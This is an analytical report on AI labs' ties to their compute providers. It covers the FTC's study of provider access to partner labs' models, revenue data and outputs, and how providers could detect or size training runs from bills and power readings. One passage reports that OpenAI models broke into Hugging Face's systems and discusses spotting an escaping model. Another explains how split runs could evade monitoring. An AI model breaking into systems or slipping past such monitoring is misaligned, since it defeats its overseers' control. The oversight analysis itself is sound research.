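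Anthropic's customers were covering more of its computing bill by 2026. According to Zinner, computing and infrastructure cost the company roughly double its sales in the first half of 2025, so investors' money must have paid for much of it. A year later those costs were 55% of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, which makes it unlikely that it needed its suppliers' investments to survive. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, so the same check isn't possible for it.

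The investments also affect the suppliers' profits. Lichtenberg reports that between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, mostly from Anthropic. These gains are largely on paper, and a fall in Anthropic's value could reverse them.

### How far shares and rent deter copying

Owning shares in a lab deters a provider from copying the lab's methods only if the provider would lose more on the shares than it gained from copying. Google's stake in Anthropic is now large enough for this to matter. If copying one of Anthropic's methods reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, Google would lose about $1.5 billion on its shares, so it would profit only if the method were worth more than that to Gemini. Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion, not counting any loss on its notes.

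But Alphabet's annual revenue is around $400 billion, and a modest improvement to Gemini across all of Google's products could easily be worth more than $1.5 billion. The stake gives Google a reason not to copy small things from Anthropic, but only a weak reason not to copy a breakthrough, which is what Anthropic would most want to protect.

SpaceX has no known shares in Anthropic, so it loses nothing directly when Anthropic's value falls, but it does depend on Anthropic's rent. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that a year of Anthropic's commitment to each provider equals about 63% of SpaceX's revenue, 4.1% of Alphabet's and 1.5% of Amazon's. SpaceX would be foolish to risk that income for a training trick if it thought Anthropic would find out and could move elsewhere. From early 2027, Anthropic will be able to leave SpaceX within 90 days, so its threat to do so is more credible than any threat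 to leave Google.

The short notice period also lets SpaceX end the deal quickly. When SpaceX described the original deal, it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. If SpaceX decided it needed those chips for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity costing billions of dollars a month. SpaceX would lose a great deal of rent, which may be Anthropic's best protection.

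Nvidia has less reason to harm any particular lab, since it wants all of them to buy more chips. Its conflict of interest arises mainly when it has to choose between customers. During a shortage, it decides who gets the newest systems first, and it owns stakes of very different sizes in the companies waiting for them. Even if Nvidia ignored those stakes when filling orders, someone at Thinking Machines Lab might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI's order would come first.

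Microsoft's position at OpenAI is unusual because it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products, so the conflict of interest there concerns how Microsoft uses material that OpenAI has already agreed to share. OpenAI openly accepted this risk in return for money and computing power that it would have struggled to find elsewhere in 2019.

### Using several providers

Labs have responded to these conflicts partly by using several suppliers. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium chips, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI once depended almost entirely on Microsoft, but according to AIStockWire's tally, its contracts with Oracle, worth about $300 billion, are now larger than its $250 billion commitment to Azure.

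Each compute provider has less power over a lab that uses several. A provider that raises prices or delays deliveries may lose the next contract, and a lab that already has code running on another kind of chip can move some work quickly. Any one provider is also less able to shut the lab down.

This protection has limits for Anthropic. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $278 billion, so it can move work away from one of them but must keep paying. A very large training run is also harder to split between companies than inference, because its chips must constantly exchange results. In May 2026, after signing large deals with Google and SpaceX, Anthropic (2026) still called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

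Using more compute providers exposes a lab's sensitive information to more companies. Anthropic now has commercial dealings with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all compute providers that build competing models. If each had a hypothetical 5% chance in a given year of letting something valuable reach its own model developers, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one leak that year would be $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Whatever the actual figure, adding a provider raises the total risk unless the lab gives each one access to less information.

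A lab can limit what each compute provider learns about its work to some extent. If it trains with one provider and serves customers from another, the second need not see its experiments. It could also give its most sensitive work to a provider with no frontier models, such as Oracle. But serving a model from several clouds generally means putting a copy of its weights on each provider's machines, and every large supplier needs some idea of the lab's plans to build for them.

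Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all have financial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. An Amazon manager who plans Trainium deliveries for both labs could know when each expects to expand, information neither lab would willingly share with the other. Anthropic's warning about "competitors in which they have invested" concerns who gets scarce computing power first, but the same investments also give a provider a reason to favour one lab by sharing information with it.

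## What the FTC found about partners' access to sensitive information

Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might gain insight into its operations, but it did not describe anything they had seen. The best public evidence of what providers have seen comes from the FTC's study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Unlike journalists and academics, the FTC could order the companies to hand over internal documents. Its staff found that some providers had access to their partner lab's models, development methods, revenue figures and plans. The staff published much less about who at each provider saw this information and what those people did with it.

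### How the study worked

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order a company to answer questions about its business even if the company isn't suspected of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3–0 to send such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies had 45 days to respond, though staff kept receiving material until September. Staff chose the partnerships among these companies because public reports suggested they were the largest of their kind. When staff wrote their report, the publicly known investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google.

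In its orders, the FTC asked for the contracts, including any side letters, and for analyses prepared for senior managers. It also asked who attended the partners' regular meetings, what they discussed, and how far each company could influence the other's decisions about products, prices and staff. On some topics, such as exclusivity and privileged access to products, it asked for material dating back to January 2022, so FTC staff could read what managers had written to one another before the study began.

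The FTC published the staff report on 17 January 2025. Staff blacked out many names and details because the FTC had to protect the companies' trade secrets. In the remaining text, "one CSP partner" (CSP means cloud service provider) is Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A "respondent" could be any of the five companies, including the two labs. "At least one partnership" could mean one, two or all three, while "multiple" means at least two. Staff wrote the section headings as if each finding covered every partnership, but they warned in a footnote that some terms might not apply to all of them.

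The redactions also make it hard to combine findings. One provider received weekly revenue data from its partner, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, but these may or may not be the same company. Except where staff relied on public statements, the report is not evidence that Google, for example, did any particular thing with Anthropic's information.

### Models, methods and embedded engineers

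Models, training methods and source code are among a lab's most valuable property. FTC staff found that multiple partnerships gave providers access to some of this technology, sometimes with a right to test it or sell products based on it. The documents also described direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models and to the processes for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, a provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, so a better method can save a lot of computing.

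At least one provider wanted access to its partner's sensitive information to learn how to build frontier models itself. It described the partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. A provider also wrote that it might miss the chance to develop necessary intellectual property if it waited for its own models to mature, and that working with its partner could help it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing" such models.

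The labs agreed to teach their partners in return for computing power, so there is nothing underhand about the partners learning from them. But the deal may get worse for a lab over time. A provider that sees the lab as a stopgap expects to need it less once its own models improve, and by then the provider may have learned much of what made the lab valuable.

At least one provider considered stopping work on its own models. Its executives agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made little sense when they had already invested in a lab. A provider that stops building its own models is less of a rival, at least for a while, but it has even more reason to secure rights to the lab's work. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation"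 and the people, computing power and data to do so.

Engineers working with a partner can pass on information that a contract or technical document leaves out. At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who might join a team at the other company, develop products with it and spend most of their time there. One respondent called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology. Another document described an interest in having senior data scientists and engineers work with the partner on model training, fine-tuning, faster inference and new model designs.

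Suppose Northmoor, the hypothetical cloud company that owns a tenth of the lab Tern, sends an engineer to Tern for six months. She will probably learn which ideas Tern tried and abandoned, and which unfinished projects its best researchers are excited about. Even if Northmoor makes her return her laptop when she leaves, she will still remember what she learned. Tern may also learn a lot from her, especially about Northmoor's chips. The published version of the FTC report does not give the number of embedded engineers or the projects they joined after returning.

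Ordinary technical support can reveal some of the same information, though less of it. The labs met regularly with their providers to resolve problems that were delaying their work. A provider's engineer trying to find out why a training run keeps crashing may need to know how the lab has divided the model among thousands of chips.

At least one of the five companies recognized that sharing could lead to copying, and described a risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research efforts. FTC staff did not identify the company, which may have been a lab worried about its own investor or a provider thinking about what a competing provider might do. One provider also wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Neither document establishes that anyone copied anything.

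### Revenue, customers and future plans

A lab sells much of its product directly through its own application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A cloud provider would not normally see those sales, but at least one provider in the study had access to customer counts and other data on its partner's own API, and viewed weekly revenue trends and customer updates. At least one contract explicitly required the lab to share financial and performance information. One respondent called the labs' financial information "very sensitive".

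Investors have good reasons to ask for accounts, but weekly figures are more useful to a competitor because they quickly show which products are gaining customers. If Tern released a coding model and its revenue rose by a fifth within two weeks, Northmoor would know, months before Tern said so publicly, that customers wanted such a model. FTC staff similarly wrote that providers could use financial and strategic information to see which of their partners' products were most in demand and adjust their own plans.

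Some contract terms also gave providers early warning of the labs' decisions. At least one partnership effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud. The provider would presumably learn of the launch in advance, because its engineers would have to prepare for it. At least one partnership gave the provider advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the provider's executives consult with or advise the lab. FTC staff found that providers varied in how much they used their rights to influence the labs.

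A provider can keep receiving information about a lab without a seat on its board. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information and that stakeholders would meet regularly. Before that, Reid Hoffman had served on both companies' boards for more than three years.

The labs also told providers how much computing they would need and of what kind. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". The provider expected to use what it learned about chips, networks and data centres to compete better. This information mainly helps a provider compete with other cloud companies, and is less useful for copying a model. A lab also can't sensibly withhold it from the company that builds its data centres.

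### Chip design and training data

The partnerships included plans to design chips together. Anthropic has said that it works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design business, on future generations of Trainium chips. OpenAI helped Microsoft refine and test the design of its Maia chip. In such work, the lab tries its models on a design and reports what slows them down, such as too little memory or slow connections between chips. The provider then changes the design.

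The lab's hardware requests can reveal something about its research. If Tern asked for chips with three times the memory, Northmoor might guess that Tern was planning models that were much larger or could handle much longer documents. According to one provider's board notes, the provider had received early access to hardware innovations through its partnership.

A participant in at least one partnership estimated that joint design had improved the price and performance of the provider's chips. This is the clearest example in the report of a provider gaining from what a lab taught it. The lab wanted better chips too, because they make its models cheaper to train and run, but they also help the provider's own model developers and any competing lab that rents them. At least one provider also saw the arrangement as a way to make sure that a major lab was not training only on a competitor's chips.

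The most worrying finding for a lab is that at least one provider had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to use it to train its own models. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. A developer records the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model can gain part of the first one's ability at a fraction of the cost of the original research. The provider wrote that access to this data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it understand the value of high-quality training data.

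Of the FTC's findings, this one comes closest to a provider using a lab's work to build a competing model, but the published text describes only a plan. It does not establish that the provider carried out the training, or that using the lab's work made the resulting model any better. Staff put the finding under a heading about what the partnerships "permit", so the lab may have agreed to this use, in which case the provider would have been exercising a right it had paid for.

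Another provider expressed interest in getting its partner's data directly. At least one lab sought, or planned to seek, training data from its provider's own products. Between them, the three providers run search engines, office software, advertising systems and video services, and much of the data from these products is unavailable to anyone else.

### Developers with no partnership

A developer can reveal information to a cloud provider without signing a partnership. Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure AI Model Catalog and Google's Vertex AI are model-hosting platforms, through which businesses can use models from many developers. At the time of the study, Amazon also offered its own Titan models on Bedrock, Microsoft offered Phi on Azure, and Google offered Gemini on Vertex AI.

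The platform owner can see how much customers use each model, but competing developers cannot see one another's figures. At least one provider had data comparing the use of its own models with that of other developers' models, and used it to make business decisions. Microsoft said in mid-2024 that its catalogue had nearly 1,700 models, so the owner of such a platform can follow a large part of the industry.

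Suppose a small developer offers a cheap, fast model for sorting insurance claims, and its use triples in a month. The platform owner can see what sort of customers the model attracts, what they pay and how quickly it responds. It could then offer a similar model of its own on the same platform, much as a supermarket might bake its own version of a biscuit that sells well. It might also decide that the developer already serves that market and choose not to compete. FTC staff did not say how often providers did either.

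Usage data is less revealing than research. The platform owner would learn from it that the insurance model is popular, but not how to build one. But the practice affects far more developers than the partnerships do. In exchange, most of them get access to the platform's customers, but no investment or discounted computing.

### The claim that separate teams handled the deals

Providers can respond that different people handle different parts of the relationship. At least one provider publicly made a version of this argument, saying that the lab's commitments to buy its cloud services were separate from its investment because the team that decided to invest did not negotiate the cloud contract.

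FTC staff compared this statement with the companies' internal documents, which suggested that multiple respondents may have seen the two as linked. One provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. Another document described building data centres for a lab as fairly safe, because the provider could resell the capacity or use it for its own work if the lab ran out of money.

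The public statement could still be literally true, because two teams can negotiate separately while the executives above them treat the investment and the cloud contract as one deal. The executives very likely do, since the lab spends a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. But a link between the two contracts doesn't imply that cloud engineers pass the lab's training methods to the provider's model developers.

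This is the only place in the report where staff compare a provider's public claim about internal separation with its private documents. Even if the claim was true, it left out the important fact that the companies valued each deal partly because of the other. A lab that hears "a different team handles that" should therefore ask who supervises both teams and what information reaches that person.

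### What the study did not examine

Staff did not discuss information barriers, the rules and technical controls that keep a customer's secrets from people who could exploit them. The contracts they collected presumably contained confidentiality clauses, but the report doesn't analyse them. It also doesn't specify who at a provider could open a lab's files, or whether people who had seen them could later work on a competing model.

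FTC staff acknowledged this gap in a blog post published with the report, where their questions for future work included how providers share information "between their AI development arms, investment divisions, and cloud teams". The answer would change the meaning of nearly every finding, because "access" could mean that a finance analyst received a weekly spreadsheet or that a researcher working on a rival model could read the lab's training code. In a few cases, the provider's purpose suggests who received the information. For example, a provider cannot train its own models on a lab's output unless the people who train those models get that output.

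Staff also approached the subject as competition officials, so they were mainly interested in whether a partnership gives a provider information that "may be unavailable to others", meaning other cloud companies and developers. A lab, by contrast, worries about whether its partner will use the information against it. The two concerns overlap, since a provider that copies its partner also gains an advantage over everyone else. But a leak could badly hurt a lab while doing little harm to competition overall, and a competition authority might not take much interest in it.

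Staff did not assess legality, so the report does not clear the companies of breaking the law. Staff also did not measure effects on competition, which they wrote would require evidence from companies outside the study. All the private documents they reviewed came from the five partners, so they could not check, for example, whether a smaller lab had lost business because a provider had seen its usage figures.

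Access also does not prove misuse. The documents give good evidence that providers had certain rights and received certain data, and that at least one wanted to use what it learned to build its own models, but almost no evidence about whether anyone broke a promise to a lab. A breach would probably not appear in the kind of document the FTC requested, because an engineer who remembers a useful trick from a partner's code has no reason to write a memo to senior management about it.

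The evidence is also old for this industry. It ends in September 2024, before OpenAI was free to sell its products through any cloud and before Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centres. Staff cautioned against applying their findings to other partnerships, and they did not study Nvidia, SpaceX or SSI. Still, Nvidia has agreed to work with SSI on current and future computing platforms. The details of that work are not public, but it sounds a lot like the chip co-design that staff described.

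FTC staff mentioned safety only in passing. They noted that developers try to reduce harmful responses, and they quoted a company's assurance that OpenAI's meetings with stakeholders would strengthen collaboration on "safety and security". In its orders, the FTC did not ask whether a provider had ever seen a worrying test result or what it would do if it saw one, which is unsurprising for a study of competition. Yet the same access that could help a provider copy a lab could also help it notice a danger. An embedded engineer, or anyone who can see how a lab tests its models, would be better placed to notice one than someone who sees only the lab's bills.

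### The commissioners' partial dissents

All five commissioners voted to let staff issue the report, according to the FTC's announcement. Lina Khan, then the chair, said the report shed light on how partnerships could "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but objected to Section 5, in which staff discussed the partnerships' possible effects.

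Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. He pointed out that staff had hedged throughout Section 5 and had said that analyzing competitive effects was beyond the report's scope. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He also warned that hasty regulation could stifle a young technology or drive it abroad, but he wanted the FTC to ensure that large technology companies did not control AI developers to limit competition from them.

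Ferguson's objection to Section 5 is partly fair. Staff often used "could" and "might" in that section, and its long list of possible harms may leave readers with a stronger impression than the evidence supports. But most of the evidence on access is in Section 4, which describes the terms of the partnerships and to which neither commissioner objected. That evidence includes the embedded engineers, the weekly revenue data and the plan to train on a partner's output. Section 5 also contains some evidence, such as the remarks about "cloning" and learning the "art" of refining models, and one provider's comparison of its own models' usage with that of others. Ferguson did not dispute that the companies had written these things. Readers who take his advice and skip Section 5 will avoid some speculation but miss several of the most informative documents.

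Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared Ferguson's concerns about Section 5. But she valued the report for describing a few important partnerships in more detail than had been available before, and she thought it left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI. Her main suggestion for future work was to examine whether contracts between these companies might include terms or design requirements that lead consumer products to restrict what people can say.

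The dissents mattered more when President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs considered both commissioners' criticism of Big Tech important because they were about to be in the agency's majority. Seven months later, the report's significance under the new administration was still uncertain, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

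### Competition inquiries into the partnerships

The best-known FTC investigation in this area, an antitrust investigation of Microsoft, began before the staff report came out. Fortune (2024) reported in November that the agency had opened it after more than a year of informal interviews with Microsoft's competitors and business partners. The FTC's demand for information ran to hundreds of pages and covered cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI.

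Ferguson kept the investigation going. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025) reported in *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* that about a third of the FTC's questions concerned AI. The agency wanted to know what it cost Microsoft to train models and why the company had cut funding for its own AI projects after its deal with OpenAI. Officials feared that the cuts had removed a potential competitor. The FTC was also examining whether the companies had structured their deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation.

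In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The demands focused on whether Microsoft makes its software harder to use on other clouds and whether it bundles AI and security products with Windows and Office. The FTC had made no final decision then, and no outcome appears to be public. Most of the reported questions are about Microsoft's power over its customers and competitors, and none are about whether it misused OpenAI's confidential information, though the full demands are not public.

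Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over recent safety incidents and harm to consumers. The subpoenas are a separate matter from the partnerships.

Merger law generally lets authorities examine a provider's relationship with a lab only when the provider gains enough control or influence over the lab. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Microsoft had not notified US authorities of its OpenAI investment because the investment did not amount to control. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, criticised large technology companies for designing deals in a way that avoided the duty to notify.

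Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three partnerships and concluded that it could not review any of them as a merger. Under UK law it can do so only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy and the deal passes a size test. The CMA closed the Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet that test. Two months later it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to gain actual control, so there was no new merger to review.

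These decisions therefore settle very little about sensitive information. The CMA would have considered how a partnership affected competition, including what the provider could do with the lab's secrets, only after finding that the deal counted as a merger, and it made no such finding in any of the three cases.

Control over a lab and access to its information often go together, but a provider can have one without much of the other. A provider's engineer embedded at a lab may see its training code without having a vote on its strategy. Google's lack of votes at Anthropic doesn't limit what it learns as Anthropic's supplier. A provider could also give up a board seat to satisfy a competition authority and keep receiving the same weekly figures under its contract.

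## What a compute provider can observe and what it must report

A compute provider can learn things it would never learn from running computers if it has an engineer embedded at a lab or a contract that requires weekly revenue figures. Even without these, it learns a good deal about its customers because it has to bill them and keep the machines working. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with providers in late 2023 and early 2024. They concluded that providers can probably tell when a customer is training a large model, and roughly how much computing it has used, from data most of them already hold. These data do not show whether the model is dangerous.

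### The records a provider already keeps

A compute provider holds its customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from. A customer can fake much of this, or rent through a shell company, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks use for risky clients, which trace the people who ultimately own or control a company. These checks matter for customers that are not well known, but Google does not need them to identify SSI.

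Hourly chip bills are hard to fake, since a customer running 50,000 chips can hardly convince the provider that it is running 500. Separate charges for network traffic and storage show how much data the customer moves and keeps. A lab saves copies of its model at intervals during training in case something fails, so storage that grows by the same amount every few hours suggests a training run. The size of each increase is a rough guide to the size of the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, although the saved copy usually contains other data as well.

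To keep the machines working, providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines. Some record how busy each chip is and how fast data moves through its memory. According to Heim and colleagues, providers generally do not look at a customer's code, training data or settings without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster running or the law compels them.

### Recognising a training run

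During training, the chips repeat one cycle of calculating, exchanging results and updating the weights. They therefore stay busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. When a model serves the public, its load rises and falls with demand, and it constantly sends answers to users.

Power readings alone can be enough to distinguish training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training from inference and from the other programs with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The weight-update step in training was particularly easy to recognise. A provider could in principle take such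 measurements without relying on the chip's own software, whose readings a customer might falsify.

A data centre holds thousands of chips, whose power readings are hard to tell apart when combined. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a whole facility's power draw and looked for the repeating cycle of training, tracking it as its speed changed. When nobody tried to disguise the work, they detected at least 96% of the training runs that an operator had declared to be inference, and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine inference. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

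These are good results under favourable conditions, one on a single chip and the other in simulation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites some evidence from real data centres, a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference across Microsoft's Azure machines. Even a small error rate could cause problems, though, because a provider that checked 500 large inference jobs would wrongly flag about five at a 1% false-alarm rate and 25 at 5%. Heim and colleagues thought 5% might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They propose asking customers to declare what they are running, checking the declaration automatically and investigating doubtful cases by hand.

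Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, probably makes training harder to recognise. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the lab adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so the lab either alternates its chips between inference and weight updates or runs the two on separate machines. A provider looking for the steady pattern of the first, long stage of training could mistake much of this work for a model serving customers.

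### Estimating the size of a run

The total computation in a training run is

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ the maximum number of operations each can perform per second, $u$ the utilisation (the fraction of that maximum the chips achieve) and $t$ the time in seconds. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A provider knows $N$ and $t$ from its bills and $p$ from the chip's specifications. It has to measure or assume $u$.

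Suppose Tern, the hypothetical lab from earlier, rents 50,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from Northmoor for 100 days. Each H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, and Northmoor assumes 40% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so

$$C = 50{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{26}$$

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If Tern used all the chips for one run, it passed that threshold on day 58. Northmoor doesn't need to know the utilisation precisely to reach this conclusion, because Tern would cross the line within the 100 days at anything above 23%. (The hardware requirement for such a run is lower than Heim and colleagues suggest. They put it at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation,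 but at $10^{15}$ operations a second those chips would perform about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Around 38,000 would be enough.)

The bigger uncertainty is whether there was only one run. Tern could have received the same bill for using the chips for ten equal runs of $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, none of which would produce a frontier model as California defines it. Traffic between the machines would help distinguish these cases, because only chips working on the same model have to exchange results. The true total could also be up to twice Northmoor's estimate if Tern trained with 8-bit numbers, because an H100 can work about twice as fast in that format.

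When a lab uses several providers, each may see only part of the computation that goes into a model. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. If Tern performed $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations at Northmoor and another $5 \times 10^{25}$ on the same model at a second cloud company, the model would exceed the threshold but neither company's records would show it. Tern might not be trying to hide anything, since labs now divide their work among suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also track how fast a customer is computing, so that they notice someone working at the pace of a very large run even if the total on their own machines stays low. They also suggest that providers pool some information, which would help but could expose commercial secrets or break competition law.

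### What the readings leave out

Suppose Northmoor has established that Tern is training one model and has used $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It still doesn't know what the model can do. The size of a run is a rough guide, because new abilities tend to appear first in models trained with a lot of computing, but two runs of the same size can produce a mediocre chatbot and a model that is expert at hacking. The difference lies in the data, the training method and the tests the lab runs afterwards.

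The purpose of a training run is equally hard to observe. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a much lower reporting threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Northmoor could not have applied that test from its meters, because chips doing the same arithmetic use much the same power on genomes as on novels. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider cannot verify what type of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data.

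A provider might occasionally see signs of danger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 must have sent traffic over a network, and its operator could have noticed connections to an unfamiliar address. But labs routinely download data and software, and a provider that saw only the volume and destination of the traffic would struggle to tell an escaping model from an engineer downloading a dataset.

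Physical readings can also reveal information a lab wants to keep private. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites 2022 research showing that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals the structure of the neural network running on it. This would presumably be much harder with 50,000 chips than it was with one. Still, a provider that installs more precise meters to detect dangerous training may also collect clues about how its competitor designs models.

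### Encryption and confidential computing

Labs can encrypt their files and network traffic so that a provider could not read any copies it made. The provider can still see how much data a lab stores and moves, and when. With ordinary encryption, a chip also normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and someone who controls the machine might read it then.

Confidential computing narrows this gap. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to see into. Nvidia's H100 and server processors from Intel and AMD have one. A lab that trains inside such environments hides its code, data and weights from the provider, and may also hide some of the chip's internal performance readings. It can't hide the number of chips it rents or the electricity they use, so Northmoor's calculation would still work.

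The same hardware could let a lab show an outsider more than a cloud company sees today. The protected area can produce a signed statement about the program running inside it, which the recipient can check without seeing anything else. Tern could use one to prove it had run a particular safety test and obtained a particular score. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes meters built into the chip that would count its activity, and hardware-backed reports that would assure a regulator that the readings came from the right machine. A lab that fears its provider could therefore satisfy a safety rule without opening its research to a competitor. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The techniques also depend on the lab agreeing to take part or a law requiring it to.

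### Chip sellers

A company that sells chips but does not run the data centre can calculate the maximum computing available to the buyer from the number and speed of the chips it delivered. Without hourly bills, power meters or network logs, it can't tell whether the buyer spent the past three months on one large run or many small ones. Sometimes it does not know who is using the chips. Many of Nvidia's, for example, go to cloud companies that rent them to labs.

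How much Google can observe of Anthropic's TPU use depends partly on how Anthropic gets the chips. Google can meter the TPUs that Anthropic rents through its cloud. It would see much less of those that Anthropic gets in finished racks, unless Google also runs the data center or the contract lets it collect readings. What Nvidia can see of SSI's coming training runs depends on who hosts the new Vera Rubin systems, and neither company has announced the host. Nvidia may learn far more from its research collaboration with SSI than from having made the chips.

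### The US proposals of 2024

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar rules for compute providers. The US government would set a computing threshold, adjust it as technology changed, and tell providers which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report.

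Biden's executive order of October 2023 took up part of this idea. The following January, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024), which administers export controls, proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report certain training runs by those customers. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have required Microsoft to report OpenAI's training runs. Under the executive order, American labs reported their own large runs.

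A provider's duty to report would have depended on what it knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which BIS could infer from wilful blindness. A cloud company could not have escaped the rule by deliberately avoiding the evidence. But it would also have had to judge whether a customer's model could have capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, and a provider that sees only chips and power use cannot observe capabilities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that BIS had not clearly explained the purpose of monitoring AI training. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended going ahead only with customer identification for now.

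BIS published another proposal that September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required quarterly reports from companies whose models or hardware exceeded certain thresholds. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives these as more than $10^{26}$ operations for a model, and at least $10^{20}$ operations a second for a computing cluster with very fast connections. The reports would also have covered plans for the next six months. Northmoor would have reported that its cluster existed, and Tern would have reported the training run. A regulator could then have compared the two reports as a modest check on a lab's honesty.

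Neither proposal appears to have become law. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including the instructions behind the training-run reports and the September proposal. The customer-identification rules also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so they could have survived the revocation. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed those rules as unfinished, and no final version seems to have followed.

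### The computing-cluster clause in SB 1047

California came closer to regulating providers' dealings with American labs with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have written procedures for customers renting enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. According to the California Legislature's summary of a late version, these procedures included assessing whether a prospective customer planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using for training, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

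The bill would have required providers to keep records of these steps and give them to the state's attorney general on request. This is weaker than a duty to report, because the attorney general would first have had to suspect something, but it would at least have ensured that someone at the provider asked the question and recorded the answer.

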